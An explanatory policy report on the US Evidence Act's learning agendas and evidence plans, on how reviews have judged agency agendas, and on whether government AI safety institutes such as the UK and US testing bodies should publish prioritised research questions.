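# Learning agendas for AI safety institutes and how the institutes should set research priorities

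## What is a learning agenda, and what do AI safety institutes do?

A learning agenda is a government agency's plan for answering the questions it needs answered to do its work well. The term comes from the United States, where the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) requires the 24 largest federal agencies to publish one. President Trump signed the act in January 2019. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, and others followed.

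Learning agendas and AI safety institutes have so far had little connection. The Evidence Act applies only in the United States, and it places the duty on whole departments. The Commerce Department must publish a plan, but the AI centre within it need not. Institutes do publish research agendas, in which they state what they study or plan to study, but no law specifies what these must contain.

### Learning agendas

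*Learning agendas* (Newcomer, Olejniczak and Hart, 2022) defines a learning agenda as a set of prioritised questions about what an organisation needs to know for its future decisions. The paper examines the early American examples and draws on interviews with the officials who led the work on them. In one example, the Small Business Administration, the federal agency that helps small firms get loans, wanted to know how its lending affects jobs, revenue and exports in the long run.

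A priority question is one that an agency has formally listed, such as whether the Small Business Administration's loans create jobs. The agency can count its loans, but the count doesn't show whether borrowers grew because of them, since some of those firms would have grown anyway. To find out, somebody would have to follow borrowers for years and compare them with similar firms that did not borrow. If the agency learned that its loans created few jobs, it would have reason to lend differently. Its agenda also listed relevant datasets, earlier research, and the work it meant to fund over the following two years.

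Choosing the questions is a large part of writing a learning agenda. Newcomer and colleagues recount that when the Department of Housing and Urban Development updated its agenda in 2017, it had to choose from more than 500 candidate questions under eight themes. In 2019 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues the rules under the Evidence Act, told agencies to favour questions whose answers would most affect their performance, and to make the questions specific enough to answer.

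An agency's strategy states its goals, such as helping small firms export more. Its learning agenda, which is part of the strategic plan, covers what the agency doesn't know about reaching those goals, such as whether its loans help firms export at all. Unlike a budget, a learning agenda doesn't provide money, and the first round of agendas had no dedicated funding, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *If We've Learned Anything It is that Learning Agendas Bring Evidence into Policymaking*. Under OMB's more recent *Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025), agencies submit their proposed questions with their budget request, which has to cover the staff and money for answering them.

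The difference between a learning agenda and a list of research interests matters most for AI. A body that writes "small-business finance" or "loss of control" on its website hasn't committed to anything, so nobody can show two years later that it failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has its own evidence-building plan, says its priority questions are structured to show how it will pursue each answer. The statute requires agencies to list data, methods and expected obstacles as well as questions. Outsiders can then check whether the work was done, or offer to do some of it. FAS and Cornell University have run a pilot in which graduate students research questions from federal learning agendas for the agencies.

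For the first few years, agencies published a learning agenda every four years and a separate annual evaluation plan, which listed the significant evaluations they would carry out in the next fiscal year. Starting with the planning cycle for fiscal year 2027, OMB has had agencies combine the two in a single yearly document called the evidence plan. The Data Foundation's *Learning Agenda, Evidence Plans & Annual Evaluation Plans* archives all three kinds of document.

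### Two meanings of "evaluation"

The term "annual evaluation plan" has a different meaning in American law than it would have for staff at an AI safety institute, who would probably picture a calendar of tests on new AI models.

The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines evaluation as a systematic assessment of "programs, policies, and organizations", intended to establish how effective and efficient they are. This is programme evaluation, which assesses something the government does. The UK institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), uses the same word for assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties, such as its ability to help an attacker or to deceive the people operating it. "Model testing" is a plainer name for these assessments.

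Suppose an institute tests a model before release, finds that users can persuade it to answer questions about nerve agents, and tells the developer. This is model testing. A programme evaluation would examine the institute's own work. Evaluators would ask whether the developer fixed the flaw, whether the developer's staff would have caught it anyway, whether the fix still worked after the model went on sale, and whether the institute could have got the same result with fewer people. An institute can run hundreds of model tests a year without investigating any of these questions.

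The annual evaluation plan addresses questions about results. The White House (2024) described it as made up primarily of activities that meet the statutory definition of evaluation, so a schedule of next year's model tests would not qualify. The learning agenda may include any kind of evidence-building, and model testing could appear there as a method. For example, an institute that wanted to know whether laboratory results predict real misuse would need both test scores and records of what happened after release.

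Programme evaluation is also different from an audit. OMB separates it from the work of inspectors general and financial controllers, who check spending, compliance and risk. An institute could pass every audit without knowing whether its testing makes anyone safer.

### AI safety institutes

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the UK government had set up earlier in 2023. According to its founding paper, the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and its three functions were to test advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

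The government named four areas for testing. The institute would look at capabilities that could help criminals or hostile states, for instance in cyberattacks or biology, and at effects on society such as manipulation and bias. It would try to break the safeguards that developers put on their systems. It would also look for signs that people could lose control of a system, including the ability to copy itself or resist intervention. The institute's research would cover subjects that companies and universities could not or would not take up, including testing itself, because testers can underestimate what a model is able to do. According to the founding paper, the institute expected to consult a broad range of partners on its first research agenda.

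The government also said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. The institute therefore relies on others to act on its findings. Ministers may respond to them, or a developer may patch a flaw, but the institute can order neither. This makes choosing what to study important to the institute, much as making rules is important to a regulator.

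The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In 2024, NIST also started a consortium around the institute with about 200 industry partners, according to The National (2026). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; NIST, 2025). It would remain within NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

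Its new tasks only partly overlapped with Britain's. They included writing guidelines on the security of AI systems, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and making voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows technology policy. The Commerce Department also assigned it to look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, the last of which is diplomatic work and unusual for a testing body.

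The centre has since changed its name again. It was still CAISI in July 2026, when its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order retiring "Artificial Intelligence" as the federal government's term, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". By 12 October the centre was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The work Reuters describes is familiar. The centre assesses advanced models for safety and capabilities, and it has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment. Its name may change a third time, because bill text from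 the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by statute.

Other governments have set up their own institutes, and in November 2024 ten members formed an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network now focuses on the science of testing and has changed its name to reflect this. The United Kingdom coordinates the network in 2026.

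| Body | Began | Original name | Later names |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| United States | November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (by October 2026) |
| International network | November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

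All three bodies have dropped "safety" from their names, though model testing remains central to their work. "AI safety institute" is still the usual label for institutes of this kind.

The European Union has stronger legal powers than the network's other members. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, test those models itself and impose fines under the EU's AI Act. The British institute has no comparable powers, and the American centre's 2025 task list relies on voluntary agreements.

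### The proposal to bring the Evidence Act to AI

Twenty researchers, most of them at American universities, made the best-known call to use the Evidence Act for AI in a July 2025 policy paper in *Science*. Their wider subject was how evidence should inform AI policy, how good the existing evidence is, and how governments could speed up the production of new evidence.

The paper discusses the Act only briefly. The researchers urged the Trump administration to use the law, which the president had signed in his first term, and picked out three of its requirements: evidence-building plans, the sharing of non-sensitive data with researchers, and a chief evaluation officer in each agency. They described the plans as a way to justify funding, which is a loose reading because the statute ties the plans to policy questions. They did not explain what an evidence-building plan for AI would contain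 or which agency should write it.

Their detailed requests lie elsewhere. They asked governments to:

- encourage developers to have models tested before release, by outsiders as well as their own staff;
- require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials;
- monitor the harms that AI causes once it is in use;
- protect independent researchers who probe AI systems in good faith from legal action;
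- strengthen defences outside AI, such as ordinary cybersecurity, where the evidence of weakness is already clear;
- help scientists to reach consensus, or at least to establish where they disagree.

The researchers mention CAISI once, in a passage about state bodies that could test models before release, as evidence that the United States still backed scientific work on AI. They never proposed that it should publish priority questions. Asking an AI safety institute for a learning agenda therefore goes further than they did, and the case for it can't rely on their authority.

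One idea near the end of their paper does point towards it. They noted that mature fields such as fiscal policy use "if-then" protocols, which settle in advance what the government will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on the response. A good priority question should similarly be tied to a decision that its answer could change. If an institute can't name one, it has little reason to put the question ahead of others. The researchers left the link between evidence and action to future work.

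*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a critique of this school of thought, argues that calls for evidence-based AI policy do not always come with substantive recommendations, and that the people making them generally want to delay far-reaching measures until the evidence is compelling. The *Science* researchers acknowledged part of the danger, recalling that tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to stave off regulation. A published list of questions with deadlines would show when an institute was late with an answer, but a minister who preferred to do nothing could also point to the list and say that the research was still under way.

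The institutes have to choose what to work on whether or not they publish anything. At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, members of the international network and the AI companies present recorded "What should evaluators prioritise?" as an open question, because money, people and time are limited. That leaves two issues. Should a government body that tests and studies advanced AI publish the questions it needs answered, along with a yearly plan for checking whether its work is effective? And how should it decide which questions to include?

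## What must US agencies publish under the Evidence Act?

The U.S. Code's *Federal Evidence-Building Activities* sets out the legal duty in section 312 of Title 5, which fits on a single page and has one subsection each on the learning agenda, the annual evaluation plan and consultation. OMB supplies the rest in instructions that it can change without going back to Congress, and it rewrote them heavily in 2025.

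### What the statute requires

Under section 312, the head of each agency must include a learning agenda in the agency's strategic plan. The agenda has to contain:

- a list of policy-relevant questions on which the agency intends to develop evidence;
- a list of the data it intends to collect, use or acquire;
- a list of the methods it may use;
- a list of obstacles, including any legal restrictions on getting the data;
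- a description of the steps it will take to address the questions and obtain the data.

OMB can require further information through its guidance.

These requirements are fairly easy to meet. An agency lists methods that it "may" use, so it can drop one later without breaking the law. Section 312 sets no deadline for answering the questions, and it doesn't require an agency to rank them, publish what it finds, or name the decision that an answer would affect. If the law applied to an AI safety institute, the institute could probably comply by listing its usual tests and a question as vague as "How can we reduce the risks of advanced AI?"

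The list of obstacles would be more awkward for an AI safety institute to publish. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models would have to declare that dependence as a restriction on its data.

Each agency issues its annual evaluation plan together with its performance plan, which sets targets for the coming year. In the evaluation plan, the agency must state the main questions behind every significant evaluation it expects to start the following year, and describe the main information it will begin to collect or acquire. The statute doesn't define "significant". *Phase 1 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (Vought, 2019) leaves the definition to each agency, but tells agencies to consider how important the programme is to their mission, how much money it spends or how many people it serves, and how large a gap in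 knowledge the study would fill. An institute's pre-release testing would look small in spending or people served, but could easily qualify on its importance to the mission and the gap in knowledge it would fill.

When developing the learning agenda, the agency must consult the public, other agencies, state and local governments, and representatives of researchers outside government. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, announced its draft evidence plan in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on 30 April 2026 and invited comments from individuals, states, tribes, companies and academics (*Environmental Protection Agency Draft Fiscal Year 2027 Evidence Plan*, 2026). The duty to consult doesn't extend to the evaluation plan, and section 312 doesn't oblige an agency to answer the comments it receives.

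The Act also requires each agency to appoint an Evaluation Officer, chosen without regard to political affiliation, to lead the work on these plans. The agency's strategic plan must include a capacity assessment, which reviews the quality, methods, effectiveness and independence of the agency's own research and evaluation.

### Which agencies must comply

The statute defines "agency" by reference to an older list, which Federal Executive Councils' *About EOC* identifies as the 24 agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. These include the Cabinet departments and large bodies such as the EPA.

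OMB "strongly encourages" other agencies, including independent regulators, to follow the same rules, but the law doesn't require them to. According to the White House's *Building and Using Evidence to Improve Government Effectiveness*, by 2024 many small agencies, and some bureaus inside the 24 agencies bound by the rules, had adopted the Act's roles and plans.

A bureau inside a department has no statutory duty of its own. The department's plan is supposed to cover it, and OMB says plans should reflect activities across the whole agency, including sub-agencies and divisions. In practice, a department has to leave most of its work out. The Department of Agriculture's *Evidence Plan* for fiscal year 2027 has three priority questions and five studies, three on rural development and two on services to farmers. None of the studies covers the department's nutrition programmes, although the White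 House requested $7.7 billion in its 2025 budget for just one of them, the WIC programme for mothers and young children.

If a programme of that size can go unmentioned, the Commerce Department's plan could also leave out an AI testing centre inside the department and still comply with the law.

### The guidance of 2019 and 2021

In July 2019, OMB issued its first memo on the Act, M-19-23, which required each of the 24 agencies to write a learning agenda for the whole department, covering the same four years as its strategic plan. The first final versions were due in February 2022. Agencies could choose whether to tie their questions to their strategic goals.

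Vought wanted agencies to include both short-term questions (he suggested under one year) and long-term questions (up to four years), and to explain how the two fit together. His example was a large grant programme. The agency's long-term question is how the programme affects participants, which may take years to answer. In the meantime, it can ask how grant recipients run the programme in different places and whether participants are reaching the expected intermediate results.

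The memo also separates learning agendas from plans for research and development, which builds general knowledge or applies it to new systems and methods. For an AI safety institute, inventing a better test for deceptive behaviour would be research and development. Whether developers change their models after seeing the test's results is a question about whether government testing works, so it would belong in a learning agenda. An institute therefore couldn't turn its research programme into a learning agenda just by rewording its topics as questions. The boundary isn't rigid, though, because the memo counts basic research among the kinds of evidence that an agency may use to answer its questions.

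The Biden administration issued the second memo, M-21-27, *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (Young, 2021). Shalanda Young, then OMB's acting director, kept the four-year agendas but told agencies to revisit them at least once a year so that they could respond to new evidence or an emergency like the COVID-19 pandemic. She asked for both questions on the administration's priorities and long-term questions fundamental to an agency's mission. She told agencies to consult a wider range of people, and warned that a formal notice in the Federal Register was not enough on its own. She also expected small agencies and bureaus to write their own plans where practical.

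Young also told agencies to release their findings in enough detail for others to review or replicate the work. If they couldn't, for instance because of national security, they were to explain why and still share the results with the officials who needed them. US guidance included this arrangement by 2021, and an institute that tests whether models can help with biological weapons would need a similar one.

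### What changed in 2025

OMB made the largest change in section 290 of the 2025 edition of Circular A-11, its instructions to agencies on preparing their budgets. That edition introduced the single yearly evidence plan and set tighter limits on what the plan can include.

| | 2019 memo | 2021 memo | 2025 circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Four years | Four years, revisited at least yearly | One year |
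| Number of priority questions | No limit | No limit | Three to five |
| Link to official priorities | Optional | Expected, alongside long-term questions | Required for every question |
| Time for the work | Short-term and long-term | Short-term and long-term | 12 months at most |
| Bureaus inside departments | Strongly encouraged to write their own | Expected to, where practicable | Covered by the department's plan |

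For each priority question, the agency must name a priority of the administration or of the agency's head that the question addresses, such as an executive order or one of the agency's strategic goals. The agency must briefly explain why it needs evidence on that priority. It then describes the data and how it will get them, the methods, the steps, the completion date, and how it will use the evidence in its decisions. If the work is a programme evaluation, the agency must also list the specific questions the evaluators will address. Finally, it states the difficulties it expects.

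The work has to fit within existing staff and resources, subject to what Congress appropriates, so an agency can't use the plan to announce a study it hopes to get funding for later.

OMB also controls the sequence. OMB's *Public Reporting and Agency Submission Timeline* (2025) set these dates for the first plans:

- September 2025: agencies submit draft priority questions with their budget requests.
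- 3 December 2025: agencies submit a first draft of the evidence plan.
- January 2026: agencies submit a final draft for clearance.
- February 2026: agencies publish the plan alongside the president's budget.
- 1 October 2026: fiscal year 2027, which the plan covers, begins.

OMB must explicitly approve the questions before an agency completes the plan on OMB's template, and must then clear the finished document. Section 312 doesn't mention approval of questions or limit how many an agency can list. Officials who answer to the president can therefore keep a question out of the plan. This is a serious problem if the question concerns the president's own AI policy.

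OMB has also narrowed the consultation requirement. It reads the statute as requiring consultation only when an agency develops its learning agenda for the first time in a presidential term. Agencies may consult more often, but if an agency replaces all its questions a year later, it does not have to consult anyone outside government about the new ones.

Some of the changes are improvements. FAS points out that agencies must now specify their data, methods and timelines, and how they will use the findings. Having to state that use will make it harder for an agency to list a question out of mere curiosity. A plan with four questions and a 12-month limit is also much easier to check than a four-year agenda with dozens of questions.

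The limit disadvantages questions that take a long time to answer, such as the Small Business Administration's question about whether its loans create jobs. OMB lets agencies work around it by listing work that answers one component of a larger question. The Small Business Administration could list a year's work linking its loan records to employment data. But the plan would commit the agency only to that first piece, and the next year's officials could drop the rest without having to explain why.

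### The multi-year agenda in law and in practice

The statute still places the learning agenda inside the strategic plan, which agencies write every four years, and OMB can't change that with a circular. OMB therefore calls the evidence plan a "standalone component" of the strategic plan, which formally keeps the agenda where the statute requires. The timetable had agencies publish the two together in February 2026, but the strategic plan was to cover fiscal years 2026 to 2030 and the evidence plan only 2027.

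Agencies have read their obligations differently. The EPA has a learning agenda for 2026 to 2030 and describes its draft 2027 evidence plan as supporting that agenda. For each of the agenda's priority areas, the draft lists the questions the agency will address that year. At the Department of Agriculture, Secretary Brooke Rollins writes in her introduction that the one-year plan fulfils the department's obligations under both the learning-agenda and evaluation-plan subsections of the law. The EPA's approach shows that an agency can follow the new rules and still publish what it wants to learn by 2030.

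*State of the Evidence Act in 2026* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a current learning agenda or 2027 evidence plan at only ten of the 24 agencies in late October, and neither at the other 14.

### A published plan, field by field

The Department of Agriculture's study of farm loans shows what an agency writes in each part of the form. The study falls under the last of the department's three priority questions, which is how to improve its business processes to serve customers better and eliminate inefficiencies. An outsider would learn little from this broad question alone.

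The next field names the study and its type. It is an "outcome evaluation" of how the department delivers farm loans. The Farm Service Agency, the bureau that makes the loans, has been removing or simplifying requirements in its application process during 2025 and 2026, and the evaluation will check whether the changes saved money and time. The evaluation question at the top of the entry, about improving service "with limited resources", is nearly as broad as the priority question. The useful detail comes in the description, where USDA divides it into three:

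- How much did the pilots reduce loan processing times?
- How much did they reduce the staff time, or the number of staff, needed to process a loan?
- Which changes had the greatest effect?

The description then says the agency will time three stages separately: from the farmer's submission to a complete application, from there to a decision, and from the decision to closing the loan. The agency will also record how staff divide their hours and how many borrowers fall behind or default, and it will survey employees and customers. It will compare the results with the same figures from before the changes.

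The published plan is detailed enough for readers to see that it mentions no comparison group, such as offices that kept the old process. This is a weakness because processing times may drop if fewer farmers apply in 2027, even if the new process is no better.

Under the plan, the Farm Service Agency will use the results to decide which changes to make permanent and whether to expand the pilots. It will look at processing times, customer satisfaction and repayment, and it says it wants faster loans without worse repayment. The 12-month limit makes it hard to assess repayment. A year is long enough to time applications, but a farmer who borrows in 2027 may not miss a payment until 2030, after the agency has made its decision.

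Under "alignment", the department cites an objective on giving farmers access to new technology, the Secretary's "Farmers First" policy, and two goals in the president's management agenda. The study is about paperwork, so its link to new technology is weak. If this entry is typical, agencies can easily tie a question to some official priority, so the requirement may rule out less than it seems to.

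The study will use existing administrative records and information the bureau gathers as it makes the changes. The entry lists the catalogue numbers of seven loan programmes that the changes could affect, so that readers can trace the study to particular spending, and ends with a few topic labels. It has no separate field for a completion date, although OMB's circular requires one. The text only calls the study "the FY 2027 evaluation".

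This format can accommodate long-range questions when the data already exist. The department also plans to study whether its rural development investments from 2010 to 2025 have improved living conditions and reduced poverty. Analysts will compare each county's funding with its score on an index of economic distress, allowing for lasting differences between counties. They can attempt this in a year because earlier staff built the dataset. The entry appears to contain an error, since it lists investment data for 2010 to 2025 but the statistical model uses the years 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015. An outside economist could point this out before the work begins because the department published its planned data and methods along with the question.

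The last part of the plan covers obstacles to all five studies. The department reports that it has lost staff who can do rigorous evaluations, and that its remaining data analysts are also covering other jobs their colleagues have left. Old computer systems make it hard for its bureaus to share data. The department also says it is still writing its strategic plan, whose objectives the evidence plan cites throughout, and that it may have to move resources away from these studies once the strategic plan is ready.

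## What have reviews of agency learning agendas found?

Reviewers have found that almost every large agency produced a learning agenda, but that many agendas didn't explain how the agency would answer its questions or use the answers. Many of the agendas published in 2022 were vaguer than the Department of Agriculture's plan for its farm-loan study. Nobody has established whether agendas lead agencies to better decisions.

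### What the agendas contained

Hofman-Graham, Vantine and Newcomer (2021) reviewed five early agendas for the Data Foundation, a Washington non-profit that works to improve the government's use of data and evidence. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already published theirs. The researchers obtained the other three in confidence from agencies they call A, B and C.

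All five agencies consulted both their own staff and people outside government. HUD even asked tenants in the housing it supports to suggest research questions. The agencies differed more in how they put the agendas together. At HUD, one research office coordinated a single agenda for the whole department. Agency C had each division fill in a template and clear it with the division's leaders, then compiled the results. That process doesn't require anyone to weigh one division's questions against another's, and Agency C's agenda made little reference to the agency's overall strategy.

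HUD listed 102 questions, and more than half combined several questions in one. Some asked for a description, such as where builders are putting new housing. Others asked about cause and effect, such as whether low-income residents of manufactured-home communities become more financially secure when they own the community through a co-operative. Building records would largely show where new housing is going up, but answering the co-operative question would require comparing these communities with similar ones under other owners, probably over several years.

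Most of the questions in the five agendas were exploratory or about cause and effect, so answering them would take a good deal of research, but only HUD and Agency B included a written plan for carrying it out. Hofman-Graham and her colleagues acknowledged that five agendas are too few to generalise from.

The much larger set of agendas that agencies published in 2022 to comply with the Evidence Act had the same weakness. Four researchers analysed the agendas of 23 agencies for the Data Foundation's *Blueprints for Learning* (2024), using generative AI to help identify some of the themes. Many of the agendas lacked specifics on how the agency would address its questions or use the evidence, and some were much clearer and more complete than others. The researchers also suspected that a lack of dedicated resources was holding some agencies back. Only one of the 24 large agencies had not published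 an agenda, probably the Department of Defense, since the Data Foundation's archive of learning agendas has no entry for it.

The agendas varied widely in size too. Hart (2024), in *Embracing Learning Agendas for Government*, counted 58 priority questions at the Department of Labor and 15 at the Environmental Protection Agency. Thirty-one of Labor's questions were about whether its programmes treated different groups equitably. More than half of its agenda was therefore vulnerable to a change of government, because a new administration could easily drop equity as a priority.

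Few outsiders have scored agencies on more than whether they published their agendas. Results for America (2024), a non-profit that rates agencies on their use of evidence, found that ten agencies had made both their evaluation plan and their learning agenda public. One was the Administration for Children and Families, a bureau inside the Department of Health and Human Services that wrote its own agenda although the Evidence Act didn't require it to. Newcomer and colleagues also single out this bureau, whose research office used its agendas to organise contracted studies around decisions about the bureau's programmes. The bureau's agendas are a closer precedent for an AI testing centre inside the Commerce Department than any department-wide agenda.

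### Why agencies wrote agendas, and what they gained

Newcomer and her colleagues interviewed staff at five agencies that had developed agendas over the previous eight years. Some of the early agencies had started without being legally required to. HUD began its agenda in 2011. At the Department of Labor, each division wrote an unpublished agenda. The chief evaluation officer combined these to choose topics for the yearly evaluation plan and divide up the evaluation money. Managers at both departments liked the results, which helped win over OMB and then Congress.

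Congress therefore modelled a requirement for 24 agencies partly on the experience of a few willing ones. An agency that writes an agenda because its managers want answers may get more out of it than one writing it to meet a deadline. Newcomer and colleagues warned of a "tremendous risk" that the mandate would produce a "check-the-box" exercise.

Most of the benefits that officials described came from the conversations they had while writing an agenda. Analysts got to know senior officials and found out what they wanted to learn. Programme managers who complained of a gap in their knowledge could discover that the agency already had data to fill it. Newcomer and colleagues conclude that developing an agenda matters as well as the document itself. If so, reviewers who read only the finished agendas will miss much of the benefit.

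These benefits are reasons to draw up an agenda more than reasons to publish it. An AI safety institute could hold the same conversations and keep the list private, as Labor's divisions did. Newcomer and colleagues give separate reasons to publish. Outsiders who see the questions may offer money or research, and they can press the agency to follow through. An institute deciding whether to publish would need to consider how likely it is to get such help and whether it wants the pressure.

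Who takes part also affects which questions make the agenda. Newcomer and colleagues advise agencies to collect ideas widely but to set priorities with senior leaders and the more powerful stakeholders. This makes sense if the aim is to produce answers that get used, since powerful people can act on them. But they can also keep awkward questions off the agenda. At an AI safety institute, the powerful stakeholders would include the companies whose models it tests, and a company might not want the institute to study how often developers ignore its findings.

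Later comments from supporters suggest that the warning about compliance was justified. In 2025, FAS described the agendas as "mostly a compliance exercise" so far. Hart credited agencies with significant progress, but he too wrote that agencies must use their agendas for the agendas to be as useful as intended. Both want learning agendas to succeed, so their admissions are worth taking seriously. Neither counted how many decisions the agendas had influenced.

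### What agencies had to work with

The most detailed evidence on staffing and money is in *Agencies Need Additional Guidance to Assess Their Capacity* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covers capacity assessments, which are the agencies' reviews of their own evidence work, rather than learning agendas. It is relevant here because agencies had to produce their first assessments and agendas at the same time, directed by the same evaluation officers.

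GAO coded the assessments of 23 agencies and interviewed officials at all 24. The Department of Defense hadn't published an assessment, which its officials blamed on reorganisations, including the closure of one of its offices. GAO didn't check whether the agencies' self-assessments were accurate.

Officials at 21 of the 23 agencies said the exercise had helped them understand what evidence work they were already doing, GAO reports. They also described a number of difficulties:

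- At 16 agencies, officials had struggled with limited time or resources. Some agencies paid for the work with funds they had set aside for evaluations.
- At 12 agencies, staff did not agree on what the basic terms meant. Some confused evaluation with audits or research studies when they answered questions for the assessment.
- At 12 agencies, people involved in the assessments had since left, including the evaluation officer in several cases.
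- At eight agencies, officials did not understand what the assessments were for or how others might use them.

Officials expected some of these problems to fade after the first round. By early 2024 they had told GAO that more staff were supporting their evaluation officers, and OMB has since had a group of officials write advice on methods. The cost of planning is a more lasting problem, particularly since Congress gave the first learning agendas no dedicated funding. When an agency spends evaluation money on describing its evaluations, it has less for carrying them out. At a small AI safety institute, the people best qualified to write an agenda would probably be the ones who test models, so writing it would take time away from testing.

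GAO also found that three agencies presented their findings mainly as recommendations, without fully identifying the gaps behind them. Officials at two of these agencies said they had identified the gaps in a more detailed internal version. They left this detail out of the public version, sometimes because leaders or staff worried about how it would look. Two agencies are not many, but an AI safety institute should expect the same pressure to leave out its weaknesses when it publishes. It would also have a security reason for doing so, which its critics could not easily check.

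### Continuity after 2025

The Data Foundation's *Annual Evaluation Plans* is an archive of the plans that agencies published in the years before OMB merged them into the evidence plan. As it stood in June 2026, its entries gave these totals for the 24 large agencies:

| Fiscal year | Agencies with a plan in the archive | Agencies without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21 | Defense, Interior, Transportation |
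| 2023 | 23 | Defense |
| 2024 | 23 | Defense |
| 2025 | 22 | Defense, Labor |
| 2026 | 14 | Agriculture, Education, Energy, Interior, State, Transportation, Treasury, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Office of Personnel Management, Agency for International Development |

The drop from 22 to 14 came with the 2026 plans, which agencies were supposed to publish in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump returned to office. A missing plan doesn't always mean that an agency chose to stop planning. The administration shut down the Agency for International Development in 2025. The archive has a 2027 document from Transportation, and Agriculture published the 2027 evidence plan that contains the farm-loan study. The archive has nothing from Labor for 2025 but does for 2026. It may also lack some documents that agencies published.

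The total for 2026 may be too high because of how it counts the Commerce Department, which houses the American AI testing centre. Most agencies have one entry for each year, but Commerce has a single entry for 2022 to 2026. Counting it for 2026 assumes that the document still described what the department planned to evaluate.

Many agencies have been slow to publish current plans. Ma and colleagues' October 2026 count of ten agencies with current plans was lower than the archive's total for any of these years. The two counts cover different documents, so they aren't directly comparable, but neither suggests that agencies were publishing such plans routinely.

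During 2025 agencies also lost much of their ability to carry out evaluations. According to the Data Foundation's first *Evidence Capacity Pulse Report* (2025), agencies were ending some multi-year evaluations early by March. Evaluation and data firms laid off more than 2,000 people that month, and several were planning to cut as much as half of their workforce. Because agencies contract out many evaluations, these layoffs can leave an agency with an evaluation officer but nobody to run its studies.

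In June, the Data Foundation (2025) reported some improvement. Agencies had reinstated some contracts, were gradually filling key posts under the Evidence Act, and were issuing their annual evaluation plans. But other agencies, and perhaps some of the same ones, were making substantial cuts to their evaluation functions, so a newly published plan was poor evidence that an agency could still carry out the evaluations in it. By December, the Data Foundation's *2025-in-Review* (2025) described the changes across the system as increasing and compounding.

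The foundation gathered part of this information through confidential submissions, which it began collecting in February 2025. People who had lost their jobs or contracts had more reason to write in than people whose offices were unaffected, so the submissions are better evidence of the kinds of cuts than of their total size. The Department of Agriculture itself reported losing evaluators, which shows that the problem was real in at least one department.

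A legal duty to publish a learning agenda gives an AI safety institute limited protection. The Evidence Act remained in force throughout 2025, but officials still ended studies and cut the staff who would have answered the agendas' questions.

### Whether agendas change decisions

The best available baseline is a survey of about 4,000 managers at the 24 agencies, which GAO carried out between July and December 2020 and describes in *Practices to Help Manage and Assess the Results of Federal Efforts* (2023). The response rate was 56 per cent. About a third of the managers said they had access to evaluations that could help them run their programmes. Most agencies had not yet published a learning agenda in 2020, so a second survey could show whether that share has risen since.

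GAO's *Federal Programs* (2026) still relied on the 2020 figure in July 2026, four years after the first required agendas came out. GAO credits federal performance laws with increasing agencies' use of performance data in decisions, but it doesn't separate out any effect of learning agendas. Those laws go back to 1993, and performance data are mostly routine measures such as how many people a programme served. GAO also concludes that Congress and the administration often lack the evidence they need to improve programmes or direct money to the better ones.

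Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, argues instead that the government now has plenty of evidence, including learning agendas, but lacks a reliable way to make Congress use it in funding decisions. It recalls a warning that the 1993 law would remain "largely a paper exercise" without a closer link between results and budgets. If the watchdog is right, better questions alone will do little for an agency. An AI safety institute without powers of its own could have the same problem.

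In *Measuring Progress* (2024), a survey by the Data Foundation and the American Evaluation Association, about half of the evaluation officials who responded rated their organisation as more than "somewhat" successful in its evaluation functions. The foundation printed this result under the heading "Mission Success: The Evidence Act Works". That claims more than the survey can support, because the officials were grading work they were responsible for, and many owed their posts to the Act.

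Much of the research comes from a small group of people with a stake in the idea. Nick Hart, president of the Data Foundation, co-wrote the 2022 paper and the 2024 synthesis. He was previously research director of the federal commission that recommended learning agendas to Congress. Kathryn Newcomer, who co-wrote the 2022 paper and was also an author of the 2021 review, sits on the foundation's board. Karol Olejniczak, another co-author of the 2022 paper, co-founded the Polish company that helped with the synthesis's qualitative analysis. They have been open about the agendas' weaknesses, so there is little reason to suspect them of hiding bad results. But they have mostly studied how to write a good agenda, and have assumed that a good one probably helps.

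Gallagher, Finkelstein and McNab used similar sources for their 2019 framework for writing evidence-building plans, which they built around presentations by evaluation leaders from seven agencies. Such accounts are useful to anyone who has to write a plan, but they contain less information about agencies where the effort failed, because officials are less likely to give talks about failures.

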